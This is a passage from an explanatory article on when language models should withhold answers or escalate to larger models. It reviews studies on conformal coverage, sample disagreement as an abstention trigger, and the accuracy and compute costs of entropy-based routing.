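| AmbigInst | 1.000 | 0.935 | 1.00 |

In five of the six rows, coverage has reached its limit and is still below the target. The sets contain fewer than two meanings on average, even though each question has 50 samples, so the model often repeats the same wrong answer. The grouping may also lower the number of meanings, since it merges answers with similar embeddings. A larger model helps only a little. Across the six datasets, the share of matchable questions rose from 61.1% with Qwen3-8B to 66.0% with Qwen3-32B.

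If the developer calibrates only on matchable questions, the sets are still guaranteed to reach the target coverage for new matchable questions. A system can't check whether a question is matchable without knowing the answer, so Azizi trained a classifier to predict this from the question. If a share $\rho$ of the questions it accepts are unmatchable, coverage among the accepted questions lies between $0.9 - \rho$ and $1 - \rho$. In the experiments, this coverage averaged 0.74, compared with 0.65 over all questions. Part of that increase comes from removing harder questions.

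A second detector, applied after sampling, abstained on 46% of questions, and the right answer was missing from the samples for 57% of those. Counting these correct abstentions as successes brings coverage to 0.924, but the other 43% of abstentions were on questions for which the right answer had been sampled. A trigger based on Good–Turing estimation, which uses rare meanings among the samples to estimate the probability of unseen ones, abstained on 88% of questions and was barely better than chance at detecting when the right answer was missing (AUROC 0.55). When all samples agree on a wrong answer, there are no rare meanings to indicate that another answer is missing.

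### Disagreement as a trigger

A much simpler policy is to withhold the answer whenever the samples disagree. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, drew five samples for each of 130 prompts from four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The prompts were GSM8K problems, multiple-choice questions from MMLU and instructions with a formal constraint, such as writing a sentence without digits. They computed the entropy of the final answers and called it answer instability.

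All five samples agreed in 421 of the 520 cases, and their answer was wrong in 9.5% of these. In the other 99 cases, the majority answer was wrong 61.6% of the time. Returning only unanimous answers therefore gave 90.5% accuracy on the answers returned, with no answer in 19% of cases.

With five samples, the smallest possible entropy above zero is 0.5004, for a vote of four to one, so every threshold from 0 to 0.5 returns only unanimous answers. Arana and colleagues therefore found the same result for every threshold in that range, which does not support their conclusion that the policy needs no careful tuning. At 0.6, the system also returns the four-to-one answers, withholds only 6% and is right 84.2% of the time. These figures imply that the four-to-one answers were right only about 46% of the time, so their 0.8 share of the votes was clearly not the probability that they were right.

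The AUROC of 0.963 on constraint prompts uses information about correctness, because the extracted "answer" for these prompts is whether the output satisfies the constraint, which is also what the grader checks. A system with such a checker could test each output directly instead of measuring disagreement. AUROC was 0.656 on multiple-choice questions and 0.680 on GSM8K.

Disagreement can also trigger a second attempt. When the samples disagreed, Arana and colleagues asked the model again and told it to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 80.6% to 92.3%, using 22.5% fewer tokens than retrying every prompt. The remaining errors were the 40 unanimous ones, which did not trigger a second attempt. Retrying every prompt scored 100%, which is surprisingly high given that GPT-4o-mini started at 60% on the multiple-choice questions. The grading of the second attempts needs checking before anyone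 relies on these gains.

### Testing an escalation signal

A system can pass a question to a larger model instead of withholding a doubtful answer. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested whether entropy over a small model's samples can be used to decide when to do this. They also describe checks that overturned some of their own results, and most of these checks apply to withholding too.

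A signal used to decide when to withhold a model's answer should predict that model's errors, which is different from predicting whether a larger model would fix them. On 250 GSM8K problems, with Gemma-3 models of 1 and 12 billion parameters, the entropy of ten samples predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871, but predicted whether the larger model would fix an error with an AUROC of only 0.734. The small model may be equally unsure about problems the larger one can solve and problems neither can.

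Another check is to compare the signal with the difficulty of the question. On invented arithmetic problems, entropy had an AUROC of 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another. The number of digits multiplied by the number of operations, which a program can compute from the question alone, had 0.839 and 0.830. Both runs used the same 96 questions, which suggests that differences below about 0.04 can be chance in a test of that size, so entropy from ten samples did not reliably improve on this simple measure. On GSM8K, the number of steps in the reference solution reached only 0.649, and entropy did add information beyond difficulty.

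Pishehvar and colleagues also calculate that, on the arithmetic problems, a router that always chose correctly would be only 2.1 points more accurate than sending everything to the larger model. On GSM8K, it would be 8.8 points more accurate. Routing with the entropy signal gained 4.4 of those 8.8 points.

Sampling can cost more than it saves. If the small model draws $k$ samples, the system escalates a share $r$ of questions, and one answer from the larger model costs $\gamma$ times as much as one from the small model, then routing costs $k + r\gamma$ per question. It is cheaper than always using the larger model only if

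$$\gamma > \frac{k}{1-r}.$$

With ten samples and 56% of questions escalated, routing would break even only if the larger model used 23 times as much compute per answer as the smaller one. Judging by parameter count, it used about 12 times as much, so routing took 39% more compute than using the larger model for everything. With five samples, routing took slightly less compute than the larger model and had an accuracy of 52.0%, against 48.4%. A system that already draws several samples to vote can withhold answers with almost no extra compute.

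Another signal takes less compute because it replaces live sampling with a lookup of how the models did on similar past questions. On the arithmetic problems, this predicted the larger model's success with an AUROC of 0.908. But similar questions there were nearly always equally difficult (a correlation of 0.98), so the method was only looking up difficulty. The researchers predicted that it would fail on GSM8K, and its AUROC fell to 0.518. Its default threshold of 0.5 was also a poor choice, because the resulting decisions about when to escalate were right 73% of the time, while never escalating would have been right 80%.

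On a small sample from PopQA, both models were wrong on 72% of the questions. Escalating can't help when both models are wrong, so the system should look up the answer or decline to answer. Pishehvar and colleagues suggest a router that chooses between answering, escalating and declining, but they haven't tested one.
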